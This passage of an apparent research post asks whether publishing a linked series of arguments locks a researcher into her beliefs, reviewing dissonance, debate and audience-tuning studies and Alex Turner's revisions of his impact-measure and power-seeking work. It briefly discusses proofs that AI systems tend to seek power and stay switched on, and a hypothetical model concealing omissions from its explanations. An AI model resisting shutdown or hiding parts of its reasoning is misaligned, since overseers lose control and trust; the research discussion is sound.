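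The Polish obedience experiments count against full addition. In the standard condition of the 2025 study, 90% of participants pressed all ten switches. If each of the nine earlier switches had added 0.8 to the log-odds, the odds of pressing the tenth would have been more than 1,300 times higher than for people asked to press it straight away, fewer than 1% of whom would have agreed. A gap that size would be obvious even in a very small experiment, yet Gilbert's explanation still lacked support in 2017. However, steps of 15 volts may be too small to add 0.8 each, and a much weaker effect could add up in full without anyone noticing.

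It is harder to choose between the other two columns. The recycling study and the experiment by Goldman and colleagues both suggest that a second step adds something, but self-reports could explain the recycling result, and the larger second request could explain Goldman's. On the same assumptions, about 65% of people would press the tenth switch straight away if each step added half as much as the one before, and about 80% would if only the latest step counted. Small experiments can't reliably detect that difference. The data make full addition at this strength unlikely, but beyond that one can only guess that later steps add a little.

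A series could also keep its author going even if the push from each post to the next never grew stronger. Suppose, as before, that she would have a 90% chance of writing each next post without that push and a 95% chance with it. Her chance of writing all seven posts after the first would then rise from 48% to 70%. The increase matters for lock-in only if she should have stopped along the way.

A longer experiment would settle the question with fewer participants than another two-step one. With two initial requests, an experimenter would need about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 45% and 36%. With five, the difference is between 54% and 36%, and about 110 people per group would be enough.

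## How writing for a position changes the writer's belief

Nearly all the experiments so far measured what people did, such as volunteering, giving money or pressing a switch. To find out whether arguing for a position also changes what the writer believes, we need experiments in which people argue for one and then report their views.

Writing for a position could change the writer's belief in several ways. She looks for arguments on one side and may be persuaded by what she finds. She may later remember her own description of the evidence better than the evidence itself. Or she may come to see herself as someone who holds the view. She could persuade herself with her own arguments even in a private draft, but a change in how she sees herself probably depends more on having readers.

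### Essays in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) report the largest experiment on this question in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and had most of them argue for a policy they opposed. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that people who do this feel uncomfortable and ease the discomfort by moving towards the view they argued for. In most versions of the theory, this happens only if they feel free to refuse, because otherwise they can blame the instructions.

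The study was modelled on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, with ten students in each group. Students who had freely written in favour of banning alcohol on campus shifted by 2.4 standard deviations more than the comparison groups. This effect is much larger than the averages of 0.51 and 0.81 found in two meta-analyses of similar experiments.

At most laboratories, students first gave their opinions on a nine-point scale at least a week in advance. When they came in, they read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted to collect arguments. (Bergen used harder exams instead, and a university in Tehran used 6 a.m. classes.) The experimenter simply told some students to write only arguments in favour. Others got the same task, but the experimenter reminded them that it was voluntary, asked whether they were willing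 and had them sign a form. A control group also heard that the task was voluntary, but suggested other policies for future committees to consider. Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, and then rated the fee rise.

| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support before (1–9) | Support after (1–9) | Average change | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
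| Argued for the policy, told to begin | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

These figures exclude students who guessed the study's purpose or didn't plan to be at the same university the next year, and one laboratory where more than half the participants dropped out. That left 3,822 students for the ratings after the essay and 2,724 for the change in ratings.

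Reminding students that they could refuse made no significant difference to how far they shifted. The estimated effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.07 to 0.11), and even the top of that interval is far below the averages in the older literature. But students who argued freely for the policy shifted 0.31 standard deviations further (0.22 to 0.41) than those who wrote about other policies. Both results held when Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who hadn't followed the essay instructions.

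Students who wrote about the policy moved up by one point, but students who wrote about other policies also moved up by almost half a point, so the essay itself added about half a point. The comparison students had started near the bottom of the scale, where opinions have little room to move except upwards, and hearing that the university was considering the policy may have made it seem less outrageous. After five minutes of writing, the students who wrote about the policy still opposed it, with an average rating of 2.6 on a scale whose midpoint is 5. Nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the session.

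The reason they changed is less clear. Students who argued for the unpopular policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the control group, as dissonance theory predicts. But among students who were free to refuse, those who felt most conflicted ended up least favourable to the policy, and the discomfort didn't statistically account for the shift. Vaidis and colleagues think the discomfort also counts against self-perception theory, since people who infer their attitude from their behaviour have no reason to feel bad.

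The simplest explanation is that the students persuaded themselves. Vaidis and colleagues couldn't rule this out, and they cite earlier work in which people's own arguments changed their attitudes even when an experimenter had chosen the side, particularly if the arguments came easily. Self-persuasion would also explain why choice didn't matter, because an argument is equally good whether or not the writer chose to make it. A group that only read another student's arguments would have shown whether people need to write the arguments themselves or whether reading them is enough.

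Free choice had no detectable effect on belief in this experiment, although Cialdini considers it the most important feature of a commitment. A researcher whose employer assigns her a series could therefore become as convinced by it as one who chose to write it.

### Did the students feel free to refuse?

Defenders of dissonance theory dispute the result about choice. Psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students who were simply told to begin still rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. If these students felt moderately free, dissonance could have changed their attitudes too, and the experiment had no proper low-choice group.

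In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data using each student's own rating of freedom instead of the experimenter's instructions. Among students who had argued against their own view, only those who reported high freedom changed their attitudes to match their essays. Pauer and colleagues think changes in laboratory settings and in society since the early experiments might explain why the instructions had no effect. For instance, consent forms now stress that participation is voluntary.

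In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team. They looked up 61 earlier studies that had reported how free participants felt. The low-choice students in the new study did feel freer than usual, but the low-choice groups in nine of the earlier studies felt even freer, and the researchers who ran those studies had interpreted the results as supporting dissonance theory. Sleegers and colleagues also noted that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. A student who detests the fee rise may feel less free when asked to defend it and also be harder to persuade, without either causing the other. Among students who wrote about other policies, those who felt freer became *less* favourable to the fee rise, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

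The two criticisms are also hard to reconcile. The reanalysis suggests that people shift more when they feel freer. If so, the reminder should have had some effect, because it raised felt freedom by about two points. To explain why it had none, the Harmon-Joneses need choice to work more like a threshold, with students at 4.44 already feeling free enough to respond fully. That is possible, but Sleegers and colleagues say researchers have never agreed on whether choice works gradually or as a threshold.

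The Harmon-Joneses returned to the dispute in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), asking why anyone would replicate the 1983 experiment when only one of the two experiments in the original article had shown the predicted effect. This is a fair complaint about the choice of study, but it's also a reason to doubt the original evidence. They also suggested that researchers who expect to find nothing can unconsciously produce that result. But several of the laboratories had found the classic effect before, and all of them used the same procedure that detected the effect of writing the essay.

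Their most unusual evidence is an experiment in which the language model GPT-4o changed its stated attitudes to match its behaviour, and did so more when it had a choice. They argue that the model must have picked up this tendency from people. But its training text presumably also described dissonance theory and its famous results many times, so the model may have learned what psychologists predict instead of what people do.

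The older evidence that choice matters is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 earlier studies in which people wrote essays against their own view and researchers varied how much choice the writers had about doing so. The median study had 13.5 people per group. A study needs 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size in social psychology, and none of the 104 had that many. None was preregistered either, so readers can't tell how many analyses the researchers tried.

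None of this refutes dissonance theory as a whole, and Sleegers and colleagues don't claim that it does. In the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, which Vaidis helped to revise, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues conclude that the method needs work before anyone can use it to separate dissonance from other causes. For a researcher's series, the dispute matters less than the finding both sides accept, that people who wrote in favour of the policy became more favourable towards it.

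### Arguing a side drawn by lot

Students' opinions about tuition fees are a poor proxy for belief in a thesis about AI systems, because a thesis is a claim about facts. The students also had little reason to care how well they argued. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied experienced debaters at international competitions, who cared a great deal about arguing well. The organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a topical motion, and debaters learn their side shortly before they speak.

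Because people are randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion, the two sides should hold the same views on average beforehand, so any difference afterwards comes from the assignment.

Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters' factual beliefs moved towards whatever suited their side, and that they became more confident in their position. If the motion were to ban cars from city centres, for example, debaters arguing for it would tend to give higher estimates of how much of a city's air pollution comes from cars. Debaters had a financial incentive to report their beliefs accurately, so anyone who exaggerated out of team spirit would expect to earn less. Raising the reward tenfold didn't remove the effect, so the debaters seem to have believed what they reported.

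After an hour of debate, the two sides still disagreed about the facts, even though the debaters had heard capable opponents make the best case they could for the other side. This is the closest evidence so far to our researcher's situation after the objection arrives. But debaters listen to their opponents mainly to rebut them and have no time to check anything, while a researcher can spend a month on an objection and rerun the analysis.

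The effects were smaller than those in laboratory experiments. Experienced debaters may have learned to keep some distance from their assigned side, but the competitions differed from the laboratory in many other ways that could also explain the smaller effects. The finding about attitudes seems less secure than the one about facts. Schwardmann and colleagues listed a shift in attitudes among their main results in an earlier version of the paper, which covered two competitions, but they mention only factual beliefs and confidence in their 2022 summary.

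A one-sided search for arguments could explain these results. Suppose a debater starts out undecided on a motion that has three good arguments on each side, each of which should double the odds for its side. If she looks only for arguments in favour and finds all three, her odds rise from even to 8 to 1, or about 89%. If she had found all six, she would still be at 50%. She weighs each argument correctly but forgets that she never looked for those against the motion.

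The arguments a writer finds while drafting can change her mind before anyone else reads them. If this is the main way that writing changes belief, keeping a series private wouldn't protect its author much. The posts most likely to change her mind would probably be those on questions she hadn't yet thought through, because most of the arguments she finds will be new to her.

### Remembering the message

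Even if a writer weighs the evidence fairly, she may misremember it later. E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes (1978) tested this in an experiment on audience tuning, or adjusting a message to suit its audience. Students read a description of a man whose behaviour they could interpret kindly or unkindly. For example, someone who rarely changes his mind might be persistent or stubborn. They then described the man to a listener who supposedly either liked or disliked him.

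The students wrote kinder descriptions for listeners who liked the man. Later, their own memories and opinions of him had moved in the same direction as their messages. Students who knew the listener's opinion but never wrote a message didn't show this change. The bias also grew over the following weeks, presumably because people forgot the original description and relied more on their own version of it. Most other experiments on writing and belief measured people's views on the same day, so they can't show whether the effect changes over time.

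A researcher who finds that a model left something out of its explanation could write that the model "omitted" it or "concealed" it. If her readers already worry about deceptive AI, she may choose "concealed" because it gets the point across quickly. Six months later, while writing the fifth post in her series, she may remember finding concealment. If a critic then asks whether the omissions were random, he would seem to her to be denying something she saw.

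Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues have replicated the memory effect several times since 2005 and have also found limits to it. When people tuned their messages for an audience from another social group, their memories didn't shift as they did after writing for their own group. Memories also didn't shift much when people tuned a message just to earn a reward. The effect seems to depend on trusting the audience and wanting to share its view. This fits the warning in "Cached Selves" about drifting towards whatever one's allies want to hear. It also suggests that an author should worry more about posts for a friendly forum than about a grant application written to please a funder she disagrees with.

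But these experiments used deliberately ambiguous descriptions, and the students couldn't look back at the originals. If a researcher reopens her data before answering the critic, which she can do, a distorted memory need not do harm.

### Playing a part on a public blog

Amy Gonzales and Jeffrey Hancock (2008) studied whether people come to see themselves as they have presented themselves online. They asked students to answer questions as if they were either extroverted or introverted. Some students posted their answers on a public blog, while others wrote them in a private document. Afterwards, only the bloggers' ratings of their own personalities had moved towards the part they had played.

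A one-sided search for arguments would not produce this effect, known as identity shift. Both groups had to think of examples of themselves as outgoing or shy, so if the examples alone had caused the change, the private writers should have changed too. Gonzales and Hancock's result is therefore better evidence for Cialdini's claim about publicity than the 1955 line experiment, in which an unsigned sheet worked as well as a signed one.

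Joseph Walther and colleagues (2011) followed this up by adding feedback and found that people shifted more when a response confirmed the personality they had presented. Favourable comments and votes on a LessWrong post would give its author far more confirmation than any student in these experiments received.

There are good reasons to treat this evidence cautiously. Most people are outgoing in some settings and shy in others, so a few minutes of playing either part can easily bring matching memories to mind, whereas the question of whether a model's omissions follow a pattern doesn't depend on the author's mood. The students also rated themselves soon after writing, when they could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. And no known test of identity shift or audience tuning is close in size to the 39-laboratory study, which found no effect where a hundred smaller studies had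 seemed to support one.

Even if identity shift is real, it could change a researcher's self-image without changing her view of any particular claim. Someone who thinks of herself as "the person who works on unfaithful explanations" might calmly reject post 2 and look for another approach to the same problem. Rejecting it would be harder if she thought of herself as the person who *showed* that the omissions follow a pattern.

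### Writers who already believe

In all these experiments, someone else decided what the writer should argue or whom she should please. The results therefore show that writing can move people towards a view, but not how much it strengthens the belief of someone who already holds that view, as a researcher normally does.

In the 1983 experiment, one comparison group wrote in favour of its own opinion. Vaidis and colleagues replaced it with the group that wrote about other policies, because research by Pablo Briñol and colleagues (2012) suggested that arguing for your own view may strengthen it. Because of this change, the largest study of essay writing didn't measure that strengthening, which is the effect that would worry us in a researcher.

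The effect could be smaller in researchers than in the students. A researcher has already thought of many of the arguments for her thesis, so she comes up with fewer new ones as she writes. If she is already 90% confident, she also has little room to become more so. On the other hand, the students and debaters knew they had been assigned their side, which gave them a reason to discount the arguments they came up with, and their beliefs shifted anyway. A researcher who chose her side has less reason to discount her own arguments. She also writes for months, while the students wrote for five minutes.

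Checking her argument as she writes may justify some extra confidence, but even a small unjustified increase can matter later. The objection to post 2, for example, should cut confidence in that post from 90% to 30%, which divides the odds by 21, from 9 to 1 down to about 0.43 to 1. Suppose writing the series had already raised her confidence from 90% to 94% without any new evidence. Even if she then gave the objection exactly the weight it deserved, she would end up at about 43% instead of 30%.

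To measure this directly, researchers could recruit people who lean towards a thesis, have half of them write a public case for it, and have the other half spend the same time reading about it. Both groups would then read the same strong objection and report how strongly they still believed the thesis. The experiment would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is roughly what writing the essay produced in the 39 laboratories.

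## Fitting the model to a series of research posts

The eight hypothetical posts on how AI models explain their answers resemble a foot-in-the-door experiment in some ways but not in others. In the table, "unknown" means that nobody has tested the feature over the relevant range or the results conflict.

| Feature | Foot-in-the-door experiments | The eight posts | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the next step | Another person asks for it | She decides, though others may expect it | Doesn't match |
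| Growth of the steps | The second request is larger | The claims grow from one observation to a five-year plan | Matches |
| Kind of step | Often the same sort of act twice | Always a post | Matches |
| Delay | Usually minutes to a few weeks | About seven weeks | Unknown |
| Outside reward | Usually none | Votes, perhaps a grant or a job | Doesn't match |
| Effort of the first step | Seconds or minutes | Days or weeks | Unknown |
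| Publicity | Often only the requester knows | Anyone can read it under her name | Unknown |
| What the next step requires | Doing something | Asserting something, and usually believing it | Doesn't match |
| News that the first step was a mistake | None | The objection to post 2 | Doesn't match |

### Nobody asks for post 3

The first row is the biggest problem for the analogy, because the researcher can stop just by not writing.

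Uranowitz's shopping-bag experiment and Rittle's vending-machine experiment suggest that the foot-in-the-door effect can occur without one of the two requests, but no known experiment has removed both. Milgram's work is a discouraging precedent, since only one in 40 participants went up to the maximum shock when they could choose the level themselves.

Readers and funders can supply some of the missing pressure. A commenter may write that he is looking forward to part 3, and a title that ends in "2 of 8" promises six more posts. But a reader waiting for part 3 would probably be happy with a good explanation of why part 2 was wrong, so these expectations push her to keep publishing more than they push her to keep believing what she has already argued. A grant for work on her proposed training method puts more pressure on her beliefs, because she can't easily do that work while denying that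 the method addresses a real problem.

### Delays, rewards and good causes

Eight posts in a year are about seven weeks apart. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had participants hear a large request either immediately after agreeing to a small one or two days later, from either the same person or someone new. The small request raised agreement to the large one except when the same person asked again immediately, which never happens to a researcher who sets her own pace. But we can infer little about a seven-week gap from a two-day one. The nearest evidence is that Cioffi and Garner's active volunteers still differed from the passive ones after six weeks, and the students in that study had made only one decision.

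Rewards are harder to classify than the table suggests. The dollar that Burger and Caldwell paid for a signature weakened the effect, presumably because it explained why people had signed. Forum votes come after the post, so votes that an author didn't expect can't explain why she wrote post 1, but by post 4 she knows what rewards a popular post brings. If people become committed through self-perception, a successful author should therefore feel less bound by her later posts than by her first. Salamon and Rayhawk worry about the opposite case, where the social reward is so slight that the speaker overlooks it and takes her own words as evidence of what she thinks. The outcome depends on whether the author notices how much the votes matter to her, which nobody has measured.

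It's also unclear whether a research post counts as a good deed. Ferguson and colleagues' average of 0.44 excludes foot-in-the-door studies with morally neutral requests, such as taking part in market research. A post about what a model's explanations omit seems neutral, but an author who thinks she is helping to prevent a disaster may consider it a good deed.

They also tested Effron and Conway's (2015) proposal that a good act leads to more of the same when people think about their values or their commitment to a long-term goal, and to slacking off when they think about the act itself or their progress. This would matter for post 8, because announcing a five-year agenda should then bind an author more than reporting a year's results. The studies differed in the predicted direction, but only by 0.10 standard deviations (95% interval −0.04 to 0.23), so there is little reason to expect the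 framing to matter much.

The evidence is also incomplete on belief. The essay and debating experiments show that arguing for a position can change beliefs, but not that one small assertion makes the next one easier to believe.

### Other reasons to carry on

Suppose the researcher rejects the objection to post 2 and starts on post 9. There are several more ordinary explanations for this than the foot-in-the-door effect, though an observer who has read about the effect may think he is seeing it.

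The writer may simply have better evidence than a reader who stopped at post 2. Suppose that while writing posts 3 to 8 she checked two predictions of post 2, that both succeeded, and that each success was twice as likely if post 2 was right as if it was wrong. Her odds on post 2 would have risen from 9:1 to 36:1, or about 97%. The objection divides the odds by 21, which should leave her at about 63% and the reader, who is still at 9:1, at 30%. They would disagree about whether post 2 was probably true, and neither would have made a mistake. This defence works only if the two checks were independent of the original examples. If she drew them from the same skewed sample, the objection applies to them too.

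She may also be staying where her skills are. Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for work on particular topics, it took a substantial amount to move scientists even slightly away from their existing work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that fit with past work mattered much more than the money. Being in the top percentile of similarity to the advertised topic had roughly 100 times the effect on a scientist's chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

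Most of these scientists had presumably never published an argument in instalments, so staying with a topic is normal and needs no special explanation. It may also be sensible, since other researchers have reported a "pivot penalty", in which scientists' work has less impact the further it departs from their earlier work. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data but raises other possible explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences. It also says the study paid too little attention to the benefits of changing direction.

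Myers inferred the cost of switching from how reluctant scientists were to switch, and attachment to their past claims could be part of that reluctance. Biomedical scientists may also lose more by switching than someone who mainly needs a laptop and access to models. More importantly, the finding is about topics. Although the difficulty of learning a new field explains why she still works on models' explanations, it doesn't explain why she still believes the claim in post 2, which she could drop tomorrow without leaving the field.

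A grant that depends on the agenda gives an author another reason to continue. Myers's results suggest that money is a weak way of attracting scientists to new topics, but they don't show how well it keeps them on old ones. An author who would lose her salary by retracting post 2 has more at stake than one choosing between two grants.

The last of these explanations is selection, which can make a group of authors look committed even if nobody's mind has changed. Imagine 100 people who each publish a first post. Half are 95% confident in their thesis and half are 70% confident, and each person's chance of writing the next post equals her confidence. About 35 of the first group and four of the second will reach post 8. Those 39 people are about 92% confident on average, compared with 82.5% for everyone who started. Someone who interviewed only those 39 might conclude that writing the series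 had made them surer.

### Stock analysts and psychologists

Stock analysts also publish a series of linked judgments under their own names, and economists have tested some of these rival explanations on them. *Do Sell Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* examines analysts whose forecasts of a company's quarterly earnings were far from the consensus and turned out to be wrong. These analysts then revised their full-year forecasts less in the direction of the surprise than analysts who had been close to the consensus. According to Time's *Stubborn About Stocks*, the study covered about 6,200 analysts and 3,500 companies over more than 18 years.

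A year's earnings include the quarter's, so a surprise of ten cents a share should usually move the annual forecast by about ten cents, even if the analyst learns nothing about the remaining quarters. On average, resisting revision made the forecasts less accurate, so these analysts don't seem to have known something the others didn't. The economists also found no sign that analysts gained financially by keeping extreme forecasts. These findings weaken two of the rival explanations, at least for analysts. Selection is still possible, because nobody assigned analysts at random to make unusual forecasts, and people who make them may be slow to change their minds about anything. The study also compares unusual forecasts with ordinary ones, not long series with short ones, so it is better evidence for commitment to a public position than for a build-up over many steps.

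Scientists also update too little when they have no series to defend. In *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) asked psychologists how likely it was that certain published effects were more than trivially small. A year or more later, McDiarmid showed them the results of large replication studies and asked again. The paper compares their answers with those of a perfect Bayesian reasoner who started with the same beliefs and trusted the new results.

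In one of McDiarmid's illustrations, a psychologist thinks the true effect is probably about 0.25 standard deviations and gives an 85% chance that it exceeds 0.1. A replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting each estimate by its precision lowers the best guess to about 0.07 and the chance that the effect exceeds 0.1 to about 27%.

The 1,096 psychologists in the final analysis updated their confidence substantially in the right direction, but by less than the model did. This was true whether the new evidence should have raised or lowered their confidence. Someone defending a commitment should update too little only on unfavorable evidence, so this looks more like general caution about new evidence. Psychologists who were more invested in a finding also did not update noticeably less, or judge the replications' methods more harshly when the results went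 against them.

That is mildly reassuring, but most of the psychologists were judging other people's studies. "Investment" meant a rating of how much they wanted the finding to hold up, which is a much weaker commitment than having built a year's work on it. For the researcher's case, the study is mainly useful for interpreting how far she updates. If she moves from 90% to 45% when the arithmetic calls for 30%, that alone is no evidence of lock-in, since psychologists with much less at stake also updated too little.

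### What it costs to withdraw post 2

The agenda described earlier depends on seven posts being right. If post 8's claim that the agenda is worth five years also has a 90% chance of being right, given that the other seven are, the chance that all eight are right is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 0.43.

Eight unrelated posts, each with a 90% chance of being right, would also have a 0.43 chance of all being right. But on average about 7.2 of them would hold, compared with about 5.1 in the linked series, because an early error there undermines every later post. If post 2 is wrong, for example, the six posts after it lose their support in the linked series, while the unrelated set loses only post 2.

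This gives an author a reason to resist the objection even if she has weighed it perfectly and her view of herself hasn't changed. Suppose she counts each sound post she withdraws as a loss of 1, and being caught defending a false post 2 as a loss of 2, however many posts depend on it. After hearing the objection, she is 30% confident that post 2 is right.

- If post 2 stands alone, withdrawing it has an expected cost of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and defending it has an expected cost of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. She withdraws it.
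- If six more posts depend on it, withdrawing has an expected cost of 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, while defending still costs 1.4. She defends it.

The figures are invented, and the result depends on her embarrassment not growing with the length of the series. The harm to her readers surely does grow, since a false post 2 now misleads them through six more posts. An author who cared about that harm as much as about her own losses would withdraw the linked post as readily as the standalone one. Linked premises therefore distort her choice only to the extent that she cares more about losing her work than about misleading people.

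A researcher who defends post 2 only because it would be hard to withdraw is still locked in, but not by the foot-in-the-door effect. If withdrawing it became easier, she would give it up immediately, whereas someone who had become overconfident in it would not.

Linking posts also helps counter lock-in. When later posts depend on post 2, every prediction in them also tests post 2. If post 7's experiments fail, the author has a reason to look for an error in the earlier posts, which she wouldn't have if the posts were unrelated.

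### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation makes at least one prediction that could distinguish it from most of the others.

| Explanation | What should happen after a good objection to post 2 |
|---|---|
| Stepwise commitment | Authors lower their private confidence less than readers with the same evidence, and less still if they have published more posts |
| Better evidence | Readers who see all of the author's evidence hold out as well, and those who hold out are usually right |
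| Skill and the cost of switching | Authors give up post 2 but stay with the topic |
| Funding | Authors give way once the grant ends or the funder lets them change course |
| Selection | Authors were already more confident than other people before post 1 |
| The cost of linked premises | Authors privately lose confidence but leave post 2 up |

An experimenter could test stepwise commitment by giving the same objection to people who wrote linked posts and people who wrote separate ones, then comparing how much each group revises. If the linked authors revise just as much, that is evidence against stepwise commitment. If they revise less, stepwise commitment could be the reason, but so could the links between premises, which make a claim harder to withdraw even for an author whose beliefs have moved as far as they should. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter has to ask what authors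 privately believe as well as what they are willing to retract.

An author's response to a new result that supports post 2 would also be informative. A generally cautious author would probably respond too weakly to it, as McDiarmid's psychologists did. A committed author would probably respond fully to the support and too weakly only to the objection. An author with better evidence for post 2 would justifiably be harder to move in either direction.

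The predictions differ most on the effect of payment. If authors infer their beliefs from their own unpaid work, salaried authors should find it easier than unpaid ones to drop a series, but if money keeps authors going, they should find it harder. An observer could compare paid and unpaid authors now, but the unpaid ones may have been keener from the start, so a convincing test would have to assign payment at random.

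### A study that follows authors from post to post

An experimenter could test the main predictions with a four-post series. McDiarmid's choice of material offers a way to present everyone with a strong objection without inventing one. He used real findings for which large replications had already produced results that weren't yet public. Authors could write about such a finding and later receive the replication results as real news, good or bad.

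In the linked version, post 1 would explain why a question matters, post 2 would argue that a finding is real, post 3 would explain the finding, and post 4 would propose a use for it. The experimenter would randomly assign people to four groups.

1. Some publish the linked series under their own names, one post a week.
2. Some write the same series but show it to nobody.
3. Some publish the same post 2, but write their other three posts about unrelated findings.
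4. Some write nothing, and instead spend the same time reading the notes and posts of an author in the first group.

Before and after each post, everyone would privately state their credence (the probability they assign) that the finding is real. They would then read the replication, state a final credence and, if they had published, decide whether to withdraw or correct post 2. The readers in the fourth group come closest to the imaginary twin who never published. Comparing the first two groups would show whether publicity matters, and comparing the first with the third would show whether linking does.

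Such a study needs fewer people than the 175 per group that a single measurement would require, because the first credence predicts much of the last one. If the two have a correlation of 0.7, about 90 people per group (360 in all) should be enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. McDiarmid started with 1,820 participants and could use 1,096 of them, or about 60%. At the same rate, the experimenter would have to recruit 600 people to end up with 360.

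More participants would probably drop out of this experiment, since writing four posts takes much longer than answering a survey. The dropouts wouldn't be a random sample, because authors who lose faith during post 2 are the most likely to skip post 3. The experimenter would need to ask everyone for a final credence, including those who stopped writing, for the same reason that Freedman and Fraser kept in their analysis the women who refused the soap survey.

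Payment is also a problem, because paying people to write the posts might remove the effect being studied. McDiarmid gave participants a $10 gift card for the first stage and $20 for the second, but for this study it would be better to recruit people who want to write anyway and pay them only for reporting their credences. Those reports could also change how authors behave, for instance by reminding them of their doubts. McDiarmid faced a similar worry when he asked some psychologists to predict how they would respond to various results, and he kept a randomly chosen control group that made no predictions. Here, a random subset of authors could state their credences only at the start and the end.

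Too few alignment researchers probably start a series in any one year to fill these groups. A few dozen of them could still keep sealed records of their credence in each claim before drafting the post, after finishing the draft, and a week after publishing it. Without random assignment, the records couldn't show that publishing caused a change, but they would show when confidence rose. If it rose mostly during drafting, the most likely causes are the arguments and checks that went into the draft. If it rose mostly after publication, when the author had done no further work on the claim, readers' approval or her own public stand is the more likely cause.

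## How alignment researchers with serialized agendas have revised them

Several alignment researchers have published linked work over many years and later publicly assessed it. Their records show whether people in this position ever give up a foundation of their work, how long that takes and what reasons they state. The records can't show how publishing affected the researchers' beliefs, and outsiders can't check whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

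### Alex Turner and low-impact AI

Alex Turner started working on impact measures in spring 2018, as a doctoral student. An impact measure scores how drastically an AI's actions affect the world, so that training can penalise side effects. Turner hoped that an AI with a roughly correct goal could do useful work safely if it avoided drastic actions. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalised an AI for changing its ability to achieve other, randomly generated goals. It worked in tiny grid worlds and, in a 2020 paper, in a larger and more chaotic game. In his sequence *Reframing Impact* (2019–2020), he argued that people see an event as a big deal when it changes their ability to get what they want.

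Turner heard serious objections before the sequence began. In spring 2019 Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for him, but wrote that impact measures were very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner responded by asking LessWrong readers for reasons to be pessimistic, and he spent five minutes listing his own. One was that if people could build powerful AI but not align it, the first developer to drop the impact penalty or weaken it too much would cause a catastrophe for everyone. Paul Christiano had said he thought the world was more likely to go wrong gradually, over months or years, than in one sudden disaster, and that it wasn't clear how limiting an AI's impact would prevent this.

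Turner kept working on impact measures until June 2022. In a retrospective on his PhD that summer, he called his method "pointless for AGI alignment" and said he should have stopped much earlier. This change, about three years after the objections, was in the foundations, because he no longer believed the method would help with the problem it was meant for. He remained proud of *Reframing Impact* and still thought it had correctly described what people mean by impact.

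Turner gave several reasons for taking so long. He was comfortable proving theorems about well-defined problems. He had worried about upvotes, winning arguments and someone harshly criticizing a post in the comments. When a high-status person wrote something confusing, he tended to assume he had misread it. He also suspected he hadn't admitted how little hope he had for the older approaches until a new theory gave him another reason for hope.

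Turner offered that last reason as a guess, and it doesn't depend on his earlier posts. Someone who had published nothing might also cling to the only approach that seemed to offer any hope. The worry about comments is closer to Cialdini's account of public commitment, but Turner says it affected what he was willing to publish as well as what he was willing to give up. When Quintin Pope brought him the idea that became shard theory, Turner gave it about a 5% chance of being a fairly short path to solving alignment. He wrote that his old habit would have been to say nothing in public until he could defend every part. Fear of criticism can therefore keep a researcher from starting a series and making the public commitments that might lock them in.

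He revised his view again in October 2024. He wrote that AI had developed differently from how he had imagined between 2018 and 2021, and that a robot running on a language model seemed unlikely to take an order to clean so literally that it smashed vases. But he also thought his method might one day be useful in AI agents, a more favorable judgment than "pointless". Researchers who drop an agenda may therefore partly return to it, and their reasons for thinking it failed may have changed two years later.

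### Sound theorems and a doubtful premise

Turner next studied power-seeking. Many alignment researchers suspected that staying switched on and keeping its options open would be useful to an AI with almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and his co-authors proved that in certain kinds of environment, behaving this way is the best policy for most reward functions.

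In October 2024 Turner wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper. Its proofs describe an AI that maximises its reward perfectly, and they treat the reward as the AI's goal. He hadn't found an error in the proofs, but he had come to think that such an AI is a poor guide to the systems that training with rewards produces, and that the paper might mislead people about them.

In the hypothetical series on models' explanations, too, every experiment might be sound and still provide little evidence about the systems that matter. Rechecking the 281 theorems in Turner's thesis would not have revealed the problem, because it lay in the step from the mathematics to real AI. Readers who trust an author's proofs may be less likely to question that step, and the same may be true of the author.

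After the 2022 retrospective, another researcher who had moved on from impact measures asked Turner why he wished he had stopped studying power-seeking sooner. Turner replied that he couldn't imagine anyone later crediting that work with saving alignment. The other researcher could imagine it, and added that the paper had been useful for explaining the risk to colleagues at DeepMind. An author who publicly gives up an agenda may be abandoning worthwhile work rather than correcting an error.

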